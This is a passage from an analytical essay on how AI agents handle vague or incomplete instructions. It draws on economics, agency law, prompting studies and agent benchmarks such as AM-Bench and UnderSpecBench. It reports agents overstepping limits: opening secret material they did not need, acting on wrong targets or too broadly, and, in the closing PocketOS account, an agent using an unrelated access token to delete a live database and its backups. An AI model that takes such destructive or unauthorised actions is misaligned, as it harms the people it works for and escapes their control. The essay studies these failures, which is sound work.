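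The word "literal" has a different meaning here, so this result is not a proof in favour of literal agents in the usual sense. The robot that expects teachers goes wrong because it treats everything a person leaves out as a deliberate signal. An agent that did the same with the florist's message would conclude that he wanted no exception for wholesale lists, since he would have mentioned one. A model tuned on experts' prompts could learn this habit, because experts usually do mention their exceptions. The theorem is therefore at least as much a reason to avoid treating every user as a careful writer as it is a reason to avoid inferring too much.

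### Who can avoid the error most cheaply

The calculation shows who bears the losses under each policy, but not who should. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, which gives that party a reason to prevent it when prevention is worthwhile. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) ask who is best placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. A party is poorly placed to do this if it doesn't know there is anything to weigh.

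The florist could have saved the wholesale lists by adding a few words, but first he would have had to find out that the bookkeeper needs them. Suppose a call to her takes 5 minutes and prevents a 60-minute loss in one clean-up out of 20 (these numbers are also invented). If he called every time, he would spend 100 minutes on calls for every 60 minutes saved. A sensible florist wouldn't call even if he bore the whole loss, so making him bear it would not prevent the error.

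The developer of the file-tidying product can do better by having the agent archive files instead of deleting them. The developer builds that feature once for all its customers, and price lists take up almost no space. A recycle bin that empties after 30 days would not be enough, because the trade customer disputes the bill months later.

The company that makes the model can train it to repair more faulty requests and spoil fewer good ones in every product built on it, but it can't know about one shop's bookkeeper. It is best placed to prevent other errors, such as an agent deleting the hardware dealer's wholesale lists despite her explicit exception. She has already done her part in that case, and better training is the obvious remedy. If she types the wrong year, she could have prevented the mistake most easily.

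*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which compares AI with nuclear power, reports that economic analyses tend to identify AI developers as the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. It adds that the people operating a system can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous, or as its developer learns more about it than they know. The point about autonomy applies to a florist who isn't watching the agent work. The point about knowledge applies only partly, because the developer knows more than the shop about the agent but less about the shop's records.

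Rizzo argues in *The Economics of Strict Liability* that courts cannot reliably identify which party could avoid a harm more cheaply, partly because technology changes. This is a serious difficulty with AI agents because companies changed how their models read instructions several times in 2025 and 2026. A precaution that was the user's job with one model may be easier for the company to take with the next.

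### Defaults that make people speak up

The usual way to fill a gap in a contract is with what most parties would have wanted. In their 1989 theory of penalty defaults, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that it is sometimes better to fill it with something at least one party would not want, so that this party has a reason to state its wishes in advance. For example, American courts will fill in a missing price in a sale of goods but generally won't enforce a sale with no stated quantity, which pushes the parties to write the quantity down.

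Literal reading can work in the same way. The hardware dealer knows that an agent may delete whatever she doesn't exempt. She also knows about the wholesale lists and can mention them in a few seconds, so the penalty leads her to give the agent useful information. The florist doesn't know this rule, and he may not know what the bookkeeper needs, so the penalty harms him without leading him to tell the agent more.

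A milder default would suit both shops. The agent could permanently delete only the files the user clearly identified and archive everything else. A florist who wanted the lists gone would find them in the archive and ask for permanent deletion next time. He would face a small, visible nuisance, like the 10-minute errors in the reversal, rather than a hidden loss. Nothing would change for the hardware dealer, because she has identified her files.

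A penalty default can also apply to the developer, which knows how its agent handles vague words when the florist does not. If the developer had to compensate users for losses caused by an undisclosed reading, it would have a reason to make the agent state that it took "old" to mean before 2026. In a later exchange on the economics of contract law, Ayres noted that the best rule in his and Gertner's simple model could depend on subtle differences in the parties' contracting costs. The result for experts in the invented figures is similarly sensitive, since the better policy changes when the share of spoiled requests drops from 6% to under 3.7%.

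### What the law expects of a human agent

In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for somebody else, the principal, under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, lets an agent go beyond the literal words of an instruction. According to Open Casebook's *Agency*, the agent may do what the principal's words and conduct state or imply, and what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent "reasonably understands" them. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of.

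Suppose the florist had given his six-word instruction to a shop assistant. If she knew that he always uses "old" to mean last year's lists, she should go by that. If she had seen the bookkeeper open a wholesale list last week, a reasonable person in her position would hesitate before throwing it out. The hardware dealer's assistant has a clear instruction with a known meaning and should follow it. The same rule therefore requires a nearly literal reading in the hardware shop and inference, or a question, in the florist's.

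The rule also limits how far inference can go. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the example of an AI agent that is told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a ticket to Japan, which few people would think reasonable. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent that ships something by UPS because the mail has been unreliable. The price is within the principal's limit, and the paper describes the choice as likely to be authorised.

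*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies these rules to AI agents in detail. Kolt notes that a human agent can have a duty to seek clarification, although questions burden the principal and reduce the benefit of delegating. Human agents must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. An AI agent that met this standard would report that the clean-up included wholesale lists, and such reports could help novices catch a larger share of errors. But Kolt points out that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows".

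When an agent's reasonable reading of an instruction turns out to be wrong, the law tends to leave the loss with the principal. A human agent who stays within their authority is protected from a range of liabilities. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley argues that people who act through agents should not thereby escape the consequences of their choices. This is the best argument for making the florist bear the loss, since he chose to delegate, gets the benefit and wrote the instruction. The argument is weaker when he had no say in how the agent interprets instructions and no practical way to find out.

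According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal can be liable for harm to a third party when the agent follows instructions to the letter, and may also be liable when the agent departs from them. A florist who employed a human agent could therefore be liable to a trade customer under either reading policy.

It is unsettled how much of this applies to software, which has no money to pay damages. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers who design how an agent makes decisions are responsible for not exposing users to unreasonable risks of harm, and a reading policy is part of that design. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to hold developers liable for defective design, or to make them give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense but finds no established legal doctrine for the failures of autonomous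 agents.

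## What skilled instruction-writers do, and whether it can be taught or automated

In the invented figures, novices' wording failed to match their intent far more often than experts' did. Research on how people write prompts can't supply real figures to replace them, but it does show what inexperienced writers leave out. Researchers have also tested two remedies, training the writer and having software rewrite the prompt.

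### What inexperienced writers leave out

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people with no AI expertise design prompts. The participants tried one thing after another without a system and generalised from single results. They also wrote much as they would to another person, relying on instructions where an example of a good answer might have worked better. Language models were far weaker then, and GPT-3 could react strongly to changes of wording that made no difference to a human reader, though this problem has probably shrunk. Generalising from one case is still risky, because an agent may tidy one folder well only because that folder contained nothing it could misread.

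Beginners can struggle even when they understand the task and know that a prompt has failed. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, had 120 beginning programmers at three institutions write and edit prompts for programming problems. The students had trouble with both writing and editing, even though the problems suited their level and software checked whether the resulting code was correct. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested whether beginners struggle because they lack the technical vocabulary or because they don't realise how much information a model needs, and found that the missing information mattered more. The florist likewise needs no technical terms to mention his wholesale lists.

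Subramonyam and colleagues explain such omissions with their "gulf of envisioning". The idea extends a theory by the design researcher Donald Norman, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* applies to things as simple as door handles. In Norman's theory, people may not know how to do what they want, or may not be able to interpret what the system did. Menus in conventional software help with the first problem by showing what the program can do. An empty text box doesn't show this, so users have to work out the task, the instruction and the likely result themselves.

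Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". A fuller version explains that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and asks for a toast of about five minutes with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. A user who doesn't know that a model can write to a given length may not ask for one, and a user with no clear picture of the finished toast may not think of golf until they see a draft that leaves it out. The user can then ask for another draft, but the researchers warn that this is inefficient for longer texts and that people tend to fixate on the first examples they see. Their paper is a theory drawn from cognitive science and interface design, not a trial with users.

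### Prompt gambling

An agent may have booked, sent or deleted something by the time the user sees what was missing from the prompt, whereas someone who uses AI to write a toast can read the draft before anyone hears it.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, use an agent for the first time. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, using OpenAI's Operator or a rival called Manus. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers picked tasks they knew the agents could do, and participants generally completed them. Average usability ratings ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100.

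Even so, participants were uneasy about sending the first message. Shome and colleagues call this hesitation "prompt gambling". Users don't know what a prompt will set off, and they fear that the agent will do too much. One participant felt that you have to "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect".

Some people tried to reduce the risk by dividing the task into steps and sending only the first. The agents took that step for the whole task, and the users felt trapped. This probably happened because agents handle messages differently from chatbots. A chatbot answers one message and waits, so a user can give it a task piece by piece. An agent treats a message as an assignment and keeps working until it judges the assignment complete. If someone writes "find flights to Lisbon", the agent can't tell from those words that requests for a hotel and an itinerary will follow. People who keep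 this cautious habit from chatbots therefore give agents underspecified instructions.

Other participants wrote very detailed prompts to keep the agent from going astray, which moved the effort to the start. That effort isn't always necessary. One person expected to have to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself.

Some wishes were hard to put in writing. Many participants planning holidays wanted to choose their own flights, because their preferences about air miles, stops and departure times depended on one another. One participant asked for slides about bats and got a series of photographs with very little text. The slides might have suited an expert who could talk over the pictures, but this participant knew little about bats. Another participant described the general problem: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

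Shome and colleagues argue that ambiguity does more harm with agents. A poor prompt to a chatbot may force the user to take another turn, while the same prompt to an agent can start a long series of actions, some irreversible. They did not measure this difference, because they did not test a chatbot for comparison. They also had no group of experienced agent users, so it isn't clear how much practice would reduce the gambling. Faults in the agents made things worse, and 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot.

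### Knowledge of the subject

Knowing the subject may matter more than experience with AI. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed a graduate course in data science for product managers. The class ranged from computer scientists to business students moving into technical work, and 36 of its 40 students provided data. Over four assignments, the students cleaned, explored, modelled and presented data using software with Google's Gemini model built in. They rated their own technical expertise, familiarity with language models and communication skills. Only technical expertise significantly predicted their grades.

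In this course, technical expertise was domain knowledge, because the assignments were about programming and data analysis. The finding is weaker evidence about prompting skill, because being familiar with language models is not the same as being good at instructing them, and people are often poor judges of their own abilities. The kinds of expertise were also so closely correlated that their effects were hard to separate. Good programmers would presumably have earned better grades without Gemini too, so the grades show that the assistant didn't close the gap between students, but not whether it narrowed or widened it.

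Logs of the students' work suggest more clearly how domain knowledge helps. Ma, Koedinger and Wu grouped more than 7,000 logged events by what the student was trying to do. Technically expert students wrote clearer prompts, were more likely to give context, and used Gemini to explore other solutions or improve their plans. Novices relied on Gemini more for immediate problems such as error messages.

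Some of what looks like prompting skill is therefore knowledge of the subject. A student who knows that a column of dates may contain several formats can tell the assistant to make them consistent. The bookkeeper has the same advantage over the florist's nephew. But knowledge isn't enough. The beginning programmers struggled to write prompts for problems at their own level.

### Teaching people to state requirements

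The students' prompts improved after a live demonstration and more time on the assignments. Ma, Koedinger and Wu expect that learning to evaluate the assistant's output will take guided practice and feedback. Novices may need that skill just as much, because it would help them catch errors.

The best evidence that training can improve prompts comes from *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which reports a randomised trial with 30 prompting novices, 18 of them non-native English speakers. Before and after 40 minutes of training, participants looked at examples of two small applications, such as a noughts-and-crosses game and a travel adviser, and wrote prompts to reproduce them. Their score was the average of two percentages: the share of the application's requirements that the prompt stated correctly, and the share of its features that appeared when OpenAI's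 GPT-4o followed the prompt.

Half of the participants practised only writing requirements, the conditions the result has to meet. A chatbot compared what they had written with a complete list and hinted at the most serious gap. If someone had left out the title of a Tetris game, for example, it might ask what was on top of the board. If a requirement was vague, the software could build a game based on a deliberate misreading. "Use keys to move pieces" could produce a version of Tetris in which the pieces also moved upwards. The other half watched a 20-minute tutorial with common advice, such as giving the model a persona and specifying a format, then practised with ChatGPT.

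The requirements group raised its average score from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the tutorial group gained 0.7 percentage points. Most of the requirements group's improvement came from fewer omissions, which fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while incorrect or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7.

The groups also differed in how they revised a prompt after seeing its output. In the tutorial group, five of the 15 people changed nothing, eight made superficial edits and only two changed a requirement. In the requirements group, eight of 15 made meaningful changes to requirements. So in this trial, the better writers were those who could work out from a disappointing result which requirement they had left out.

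The requirements group wrote better prompts than the tutorial group, but took 19 minutes rather than 14, and its prompts were about 70% longer. The extra effort is worthwhile for an application that many people will use, but less so for a single afternoon's tidying.

The trial also made finding the requirements easier than it usually is, because participants could study examples of the finished application. The florist has no example of a correctly tidied folder, and he can't discover the bookkeeper's needs by studying the files more closely. Training might teach him to consider who else uses the lists, but the trial didn't test that. The trial also measured results immediately after the training, so it can't show how long the skill lasts.

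The quality of the written requirements still mattered with a more capable model. When Ma, Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on OpenAI's newer o3-mini, the correlation between requirement quality and output quality rose from 0.71 to 0.80. If that held generally, better models would make results depend more closely on the user's writing. The evidence is thin, though, because most of the increase came from one game, Connect4, where the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.67. It stayed the same for noughts and crosses, rose a little for an application that helps write outlines, and fell a little for the travel adviser.

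Training had mixed results for professional writers. *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2024 study of 29 science journalists in Switzerland, which the 2024 preprint describes in detail. The journalists used ChatGPT-3.5 to write a social media post about a medical study, took a two-hour course in prompting, and then wrote a post about a different study. Half started with research on psychiatric hospitalisation and half with research on gun violence.

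After the course, the journalists rated their expertise with language models at 3.72 out of 7, up from 3.38. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.76, but the change was not statistically significant. A professor scored the posts without knowing which were written before the course, adding points for depth and subtracting them for errors. The average score rose from −2.31 to −1.08 for posts about hospitalisation and fell from −0.15 to −1.06 for posts about gun violence, but neither change was statistically significant. Ratings from 285 ordinary readers also showed no significant difference on any of ten measures, including clarity and engagement.

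Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the effect of training depends on how difficult the material is. With 29 participants, the result could also be due to chance. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of having done a similar task once before.

Course content may partly explain the difference between the two studies. The journalists learned to include sample answers, ask the model to reason in steps, and refine a prompt over several attempts. Their course was closer to the tutorial that produced almost no gain than to the practice on requirements. The journalists were also experienced writers with high standards, and some compared ChatGPT's style to a "secondary school dissertation". Still, they felt more expert after the course, without clear evidence that their posts were more accurate. If users of agents reacted the same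 way, they might delegate more without writing better instructions.

### Having software rewrite the prompt

If training is slow and uncertain, software might improve the prompt instead. Ma, Shen and colleagues ran their participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that adds structure, a role for the model and smoother wording. The rewritten prompts were better, but the tool couldn't close the gap between the tutorial group and the requirements group because it had no information about what people wanted but hadn't written.

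Jahani, Manning and colleagues ran a much larger test with image generators, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, 1,893 participants tried to reproduce a target image by describing it in words. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus that tripled their pay. The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without the participants being told. Software measured how closely each image resembled the target.

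People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting got about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. To find out how much the longer prompts mattered, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the improvement, which must have come from the better model because the prompts were the same. Changed prompts accounted for another 48%. The longer prompts did not significantly improve results on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

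Hidden rewriting by GPT-4 cut the improvement from DALL-E 3 by 58%. GPT-4 often added details or changed the phrasing, which might make a picture richer but moved it away from the one the participant was trying to copy. If someone described a plain grey chair, an added sunlit window would make the match worse. The participant wouldn't know where the window had come from, and their next prompt would be rewritten too.

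The rewriting software inferred intent and spoiled many good requests by asking for a more elaborate picture when these users wanted an exact one. An agent's harness could make a similar mistake if it expanded "delete the retail lists" into a general clean-up. Showing the user the rewritten instruction before the agent acts would at least make the change visible.

The result was different when people had nothing to copy. In a second experiment in 2025, 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary organisations, such as a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley in its logo. A language model judged pairs of logos against the instructions.

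| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share due to the better model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7% (not statistically significant) |
| Effect of hidden rewriting on the improvement | 58% smaller | No significant change |

Prompting made a large difference when a task had one right answer, as in copying an image, and little or none when many answers would do, as with the florist, who could like any of several good logos. Tidying the price lists is more like copying an image, because the bookkeeper needs particular lists and only some of the files should go.

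### The weakest results improved most

In the image experiments, DALL-E 3 helped the weakest results most, which counts against the hypothesis. In the copying task, the estimated improvement in similarity was about 0.022 for the weakest results and 0.010 for the strongest. The logo task showed the same pattern. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models*, Jahani says that advances in models can reduce inequality in what people produce. His co-author David Holtz adds that the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers.

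A simple formula in the paper shows why this might happen. It gives the quality of a result as

*Q* = 1 − e^(−*θsx*)

where *θ* is the capacity of the AI model, *s* is the user's prompting skill and *x* is the effort put into the prompt. Each unit of effort costs the user *k*. A user who weighs quality against effort will stop at a quality of 1 − *k*/(*θs*), so the result falls short of perfect by *k*/(*θs*). Doubling the model's capacity halves everyone's shortfall. A weak prompter who was 0.4 short of perfect gains 0.2, while a strong one who was 0.1 short gains only 0.05, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15.

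The formula also predicts that skilled users gain more from adjusting their prompts to the new model, which would widen the gap, but that the direct benefit to weaker users is larger. In the data, the better model did narrow the range of results. The improvement due to changed prompts showed no significant pattern in either direction.

This is good evidence that a more capable model can help people who get poor results, and anyone who claims that progress in AI always favours skilled prompters has to account for it. It is less direct evidence about literal reading, because DALL-E 3 was better than DALL-E 2 at turning descriptions into pictures, while the hypothesis is about how a model treats what the description leaves out. A more direct test would compare the plain and rewritten versions of DALL-E 3 separately for weak and strong prompters. The experiments also ranked people by their results,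 not by a separate test of skill. Each person used only one version, so the experiments compare the bottom of one group with the bottom of another and don't follow individual users as they switch.

Image prompts resemble instructions to an agent in that the user describes what they want and the model fills in whatever is missing. But the participants had the target beside their own attempts, so they could see each failure. They could try again at least nine times, and a bad picture did no harm. The formula also assumes that a bad result does no harm, because the lowest possible quality is zero. An agent may get only one attempt, and if it deletes the wrong files, the florist can end up worse off than if he had never used it. Jahani and colleagues say that further research is needed before anyone extends their findings to programming and other high-stakes work. They also made the image generators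 treat each prompt separately, with no memory of earlier ones, while an agent's later steps build on what it has already done.

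## What agents do when an instruction has gaps

Two experiments published in 2026 measured what agents do when an instruction is ambiguous or leaves something out. Each kept the task and its correct result the same and varied only the information the agent received. The researchers created the gaps themselves, so the results can't show how often novices leave them. In the invented example's notation, the experiments provide evidence about *r*, the share of mismatches an agent repairs, but not about *m*, the share of requests that contain one.

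### One task in seven versions

Huang and colleagues built AM-Bench from 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting permissions on a shared folder and finding meeting times across time zones. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions, and the researchers reviewed them.

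In one task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is to pick "a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the agent gets only the file's location. The line count is still the only correct answer in both, so an agent that writes a sensible paragraph about the file fails. This standard is harsh, but a user who wanted a line count would apply it too.

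The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Each run had a five-minute limit, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps. It is compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the full version of the instruction, including any left out of the version the agent received.

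| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
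| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Across the ambiguous and missing versions combined, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points.

Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points, and agents used 66,600 more tokens per run than with full instructions, about 62% more. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token, so the work also became more expensive. Huang and colleagues think the agents probably spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources. In one combination they examined closely, the model GLM-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex harness, the agent consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context and 1.2% of runs with full instructions. A user who forgets to name a file may therefore pay for a long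 search and still not get the result.

### The gap that looks like success

An omitted constraint is the worst gap for anyone who judges an agent by task completion, because the agent could break the constraint on every task and each one would still count as finished.

Missing goals caused failures that were much easier to see. In 80.0% of those runs, the agent left the task unfinished without breaking a constraint. The user has to start again, but knows the task failed and can add what was missing. When a constraint is missing, the user gets a finished job and has no reason to write the next instruction differently. People who learn to write instructions by repeating what seemed to work could conclude that constraints are unnecessary.

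Even a close look at the result may not reveal that an agent broke a rule. In another AM-Bench task, the agent writes a report from a website's access logs. One of the DeepSeek models wrote this report 12 times across two harnesses, six times from full instructions and six from instructions with ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were identical, character for character, but the agent had broken an access rule in five of the runs. In one of those, it had opened secret material that it did not need.

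The design of the experiment partly explains the zero in the table. In the meeting task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected material, and the description of one tool warns that it exposes credentials and is not needed. The missing-constraint version removes both, tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", and describes the same tool as providing the complete validation packet for the task. A careful human assistant might well open the packet too. So the result shows that agents don't protect material when nothing marks it as off limits, but it doesn't show that they overlook limits most people would infer.

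The florist's message also doesn't tell the agent to keep the wholesale lists. But the AM-Bench examples mostly concern access to private information, while his unstated constraint is about what must not be deleted. An agent might be more careful about deleting a file than about opening one, but AM-Bench does not compare the two.

### Different instructions, different winners

The best system for someone who writes complete instructions was not the best for someone who doesn't. These are the success rates for each model, averaged over the four harnesses:

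| Model | Full instructions | Average of the six incomplete versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.8% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |

The top three models perform almost equally well with full instructions, but with incomplete ones DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeds nearly twice as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes last with full instructions but first when the goal is missing. A company that chooses a model by testing it on carefully written tasks could easily pick one that works badly for customers who write less carefully.

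This partly fits the hypothesis, because the choice of system can shift errors from one group of users to another. It does not show that literal reading is the cause. Huang and colleagues did not measure how literally each model interprets instructions, and a model can also fail here by guessing wrongly, stopping early or running out of time. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at inferring a user's goal, but the experiment included no earlier GPT model for comparison.

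The harness rankings changed too. NanoBot fell from second place with full instructions to last with incomplete ones. Yet on incomplete instructions, NanoBot had both the highest success rate of all 20 combinations (30.6%, with GLM-5.3) and the lowest (4.9%, with GPT-5.6 Luna). Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Advice about which harness to use with vague instructions would therefore be unreliable unless it specified the model.

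Incomplete instructions also made results less repeatable. With full instructions, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in 85.0% of cases and all three times in 67.0%. With an ambiguous goal, those figures fell to 39.7% and 10.8%, so a vague instruction that works once may fail the next time.

### How much the agents' questions could recover

An agent that asks a question and gets no answer will usually fail to complete the task, although asking may have been the right thing to do. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how each run would have ended if the user had answered fully. Let *C* be 1 if the agent asked for information or permission and 0 if it didn't. Let *J* be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let *F* be the success rate of the same model and harness on the full version of the same task. Then:

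estimated success = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

If the agent didn't ask a question, its actual result, *J*, stands. If it asked, the formula replaces *J* with *F*, the same system's success rate with full instructions. Suppose an agent asks the florist what to delete and gets no further, and the same system succeeded in two of three runs with full instructions. The run then counts as two-thirds of a success. The average gain is the mean of *C*(*F* − *J*) over all runs, where *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't.

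| Version | Runs in which the agent asked | Actual success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers to agents' questions would have helped most when the goal was missing, because agents asked most often then. They would have helped little with missing constraints because agents asked in only one run in 20, although estimated success was 64.8% in the runs where they did ask. If every agent had asked and received everything in the full version, the formula would give a success rate of 76.5% for all six versions.

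That ceiling is too high for many real users. The formula assumes the answer restores all the missing information, including things the user may not know, and leaves out any mistakes the agent made before asking. On the other hand, the estimates cover only the questions these agents chose to ask, which depended heavily on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs, against 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimated gain was 27.2 points in NullClaw and 0.4 in OpenClaw.

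Agents that stop before finishing a task don't always ask the user for more information. When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex without a goal, it left 112 tasks unfinished while keeping to the constraints. It asked for more information in 55 of those runs and didn't in the other 57.

### Thirty-two wordings of one operation

In AM-Bench, an agent that consults the wrong file often only wastes effort. Ji and colleagues designed UnderSpecBench around tasks in which acting on the wrong thing itself does damage. It contains 69 kinds of task in software operations, such as deleting an unused copy of some code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or feature of a real tool.

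The researchers varied the instruction for each task along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels. The clearest states the action in full. The others remove context and add hints that the agent may be working on a live system.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from the unique name of the thing to change down to phrases like "the old one" that fit several candidates.
- Blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels. The operation takes place either in a contained area or on a shared, live system.

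Combining the levels gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task and 2,208 instructions in all. The researchers wrote the clearest wording by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases in and out. This lets them attribute a change in behaviour to one part of the wording, though people in a hurry probably leave out several things at once and less systematically.

A program scored each run by comparing the system before and after. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had acted on anything other than the intended object, as it would if the hardware dealer's agent deleted a wholesale list. It recorded an over-broad action if the agent had done more than the task required, even if it acted on the right object. Emptying the whole folder to get rid of the retail lists would count as both. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended without making either error.

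Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The paper's summary gives the higher range as a share "of runs", while the introduction gives it as a share of runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results show that the introduction is right. DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness, the agent that acted most, acted in 83.0% of its runs and crossed a boundary in 46.3% of all its runs, and 46.3 divided by 83.0 is 55.8%.

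| Model and harness | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, when it acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
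| DeepSeek V4, OpenCode | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek V4 had both the most safe successes and the most boundary violations. Four of the five agents crossed a boundary in a similar share of the runs in which they acted, which suggests that much of the difference between them came from how readily they acted. DeepSeek V4 would rank first on a test that counted only correct results, but a cautious user might rank it last.

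An unclear target did far more harm than an unclear intention. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, and 9.6% hit a wrong target. When the target was vaguest, only 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Safe successes fell less as the intention became less clear, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents can often work out what to do once they know which target is meant. This suggests that the florist's word "old", which leaves the target unclear, is riskier than "clean up", which leaves the intention unclear.

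The severity of a possible mistake barely affected how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the operation was contained and in 64.0% when it affected a shared, live system. When they did act, they succeeded safely at nearly the same rate in both cases.

Agents also asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that an uncertain target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. A vague intention is harder to turn into a question, and the potential for widespread damage does not point to any missing fact. By that reasoning, an agent might ask the florist which of two folders to tidy but never ask whether somebody else needs the files.

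These rates may be too high for the best current agents, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models and companies have since released several generations of stronger ones. The problem has not gone away, though, as the newer models in AM-Bench also did badly on incomplete instructions. The researchers also let the agents act without asking for confirmation, and a permission prompt might have stopped some of the deletions. The Codex harness in AM-Bench also ran with approvals turned off. The scoring recognises one correct action per task, so it may occasionally count a defensible alternative as a mistake.

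### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a car-rental software company, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the system. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live data on the volume along with its backups.

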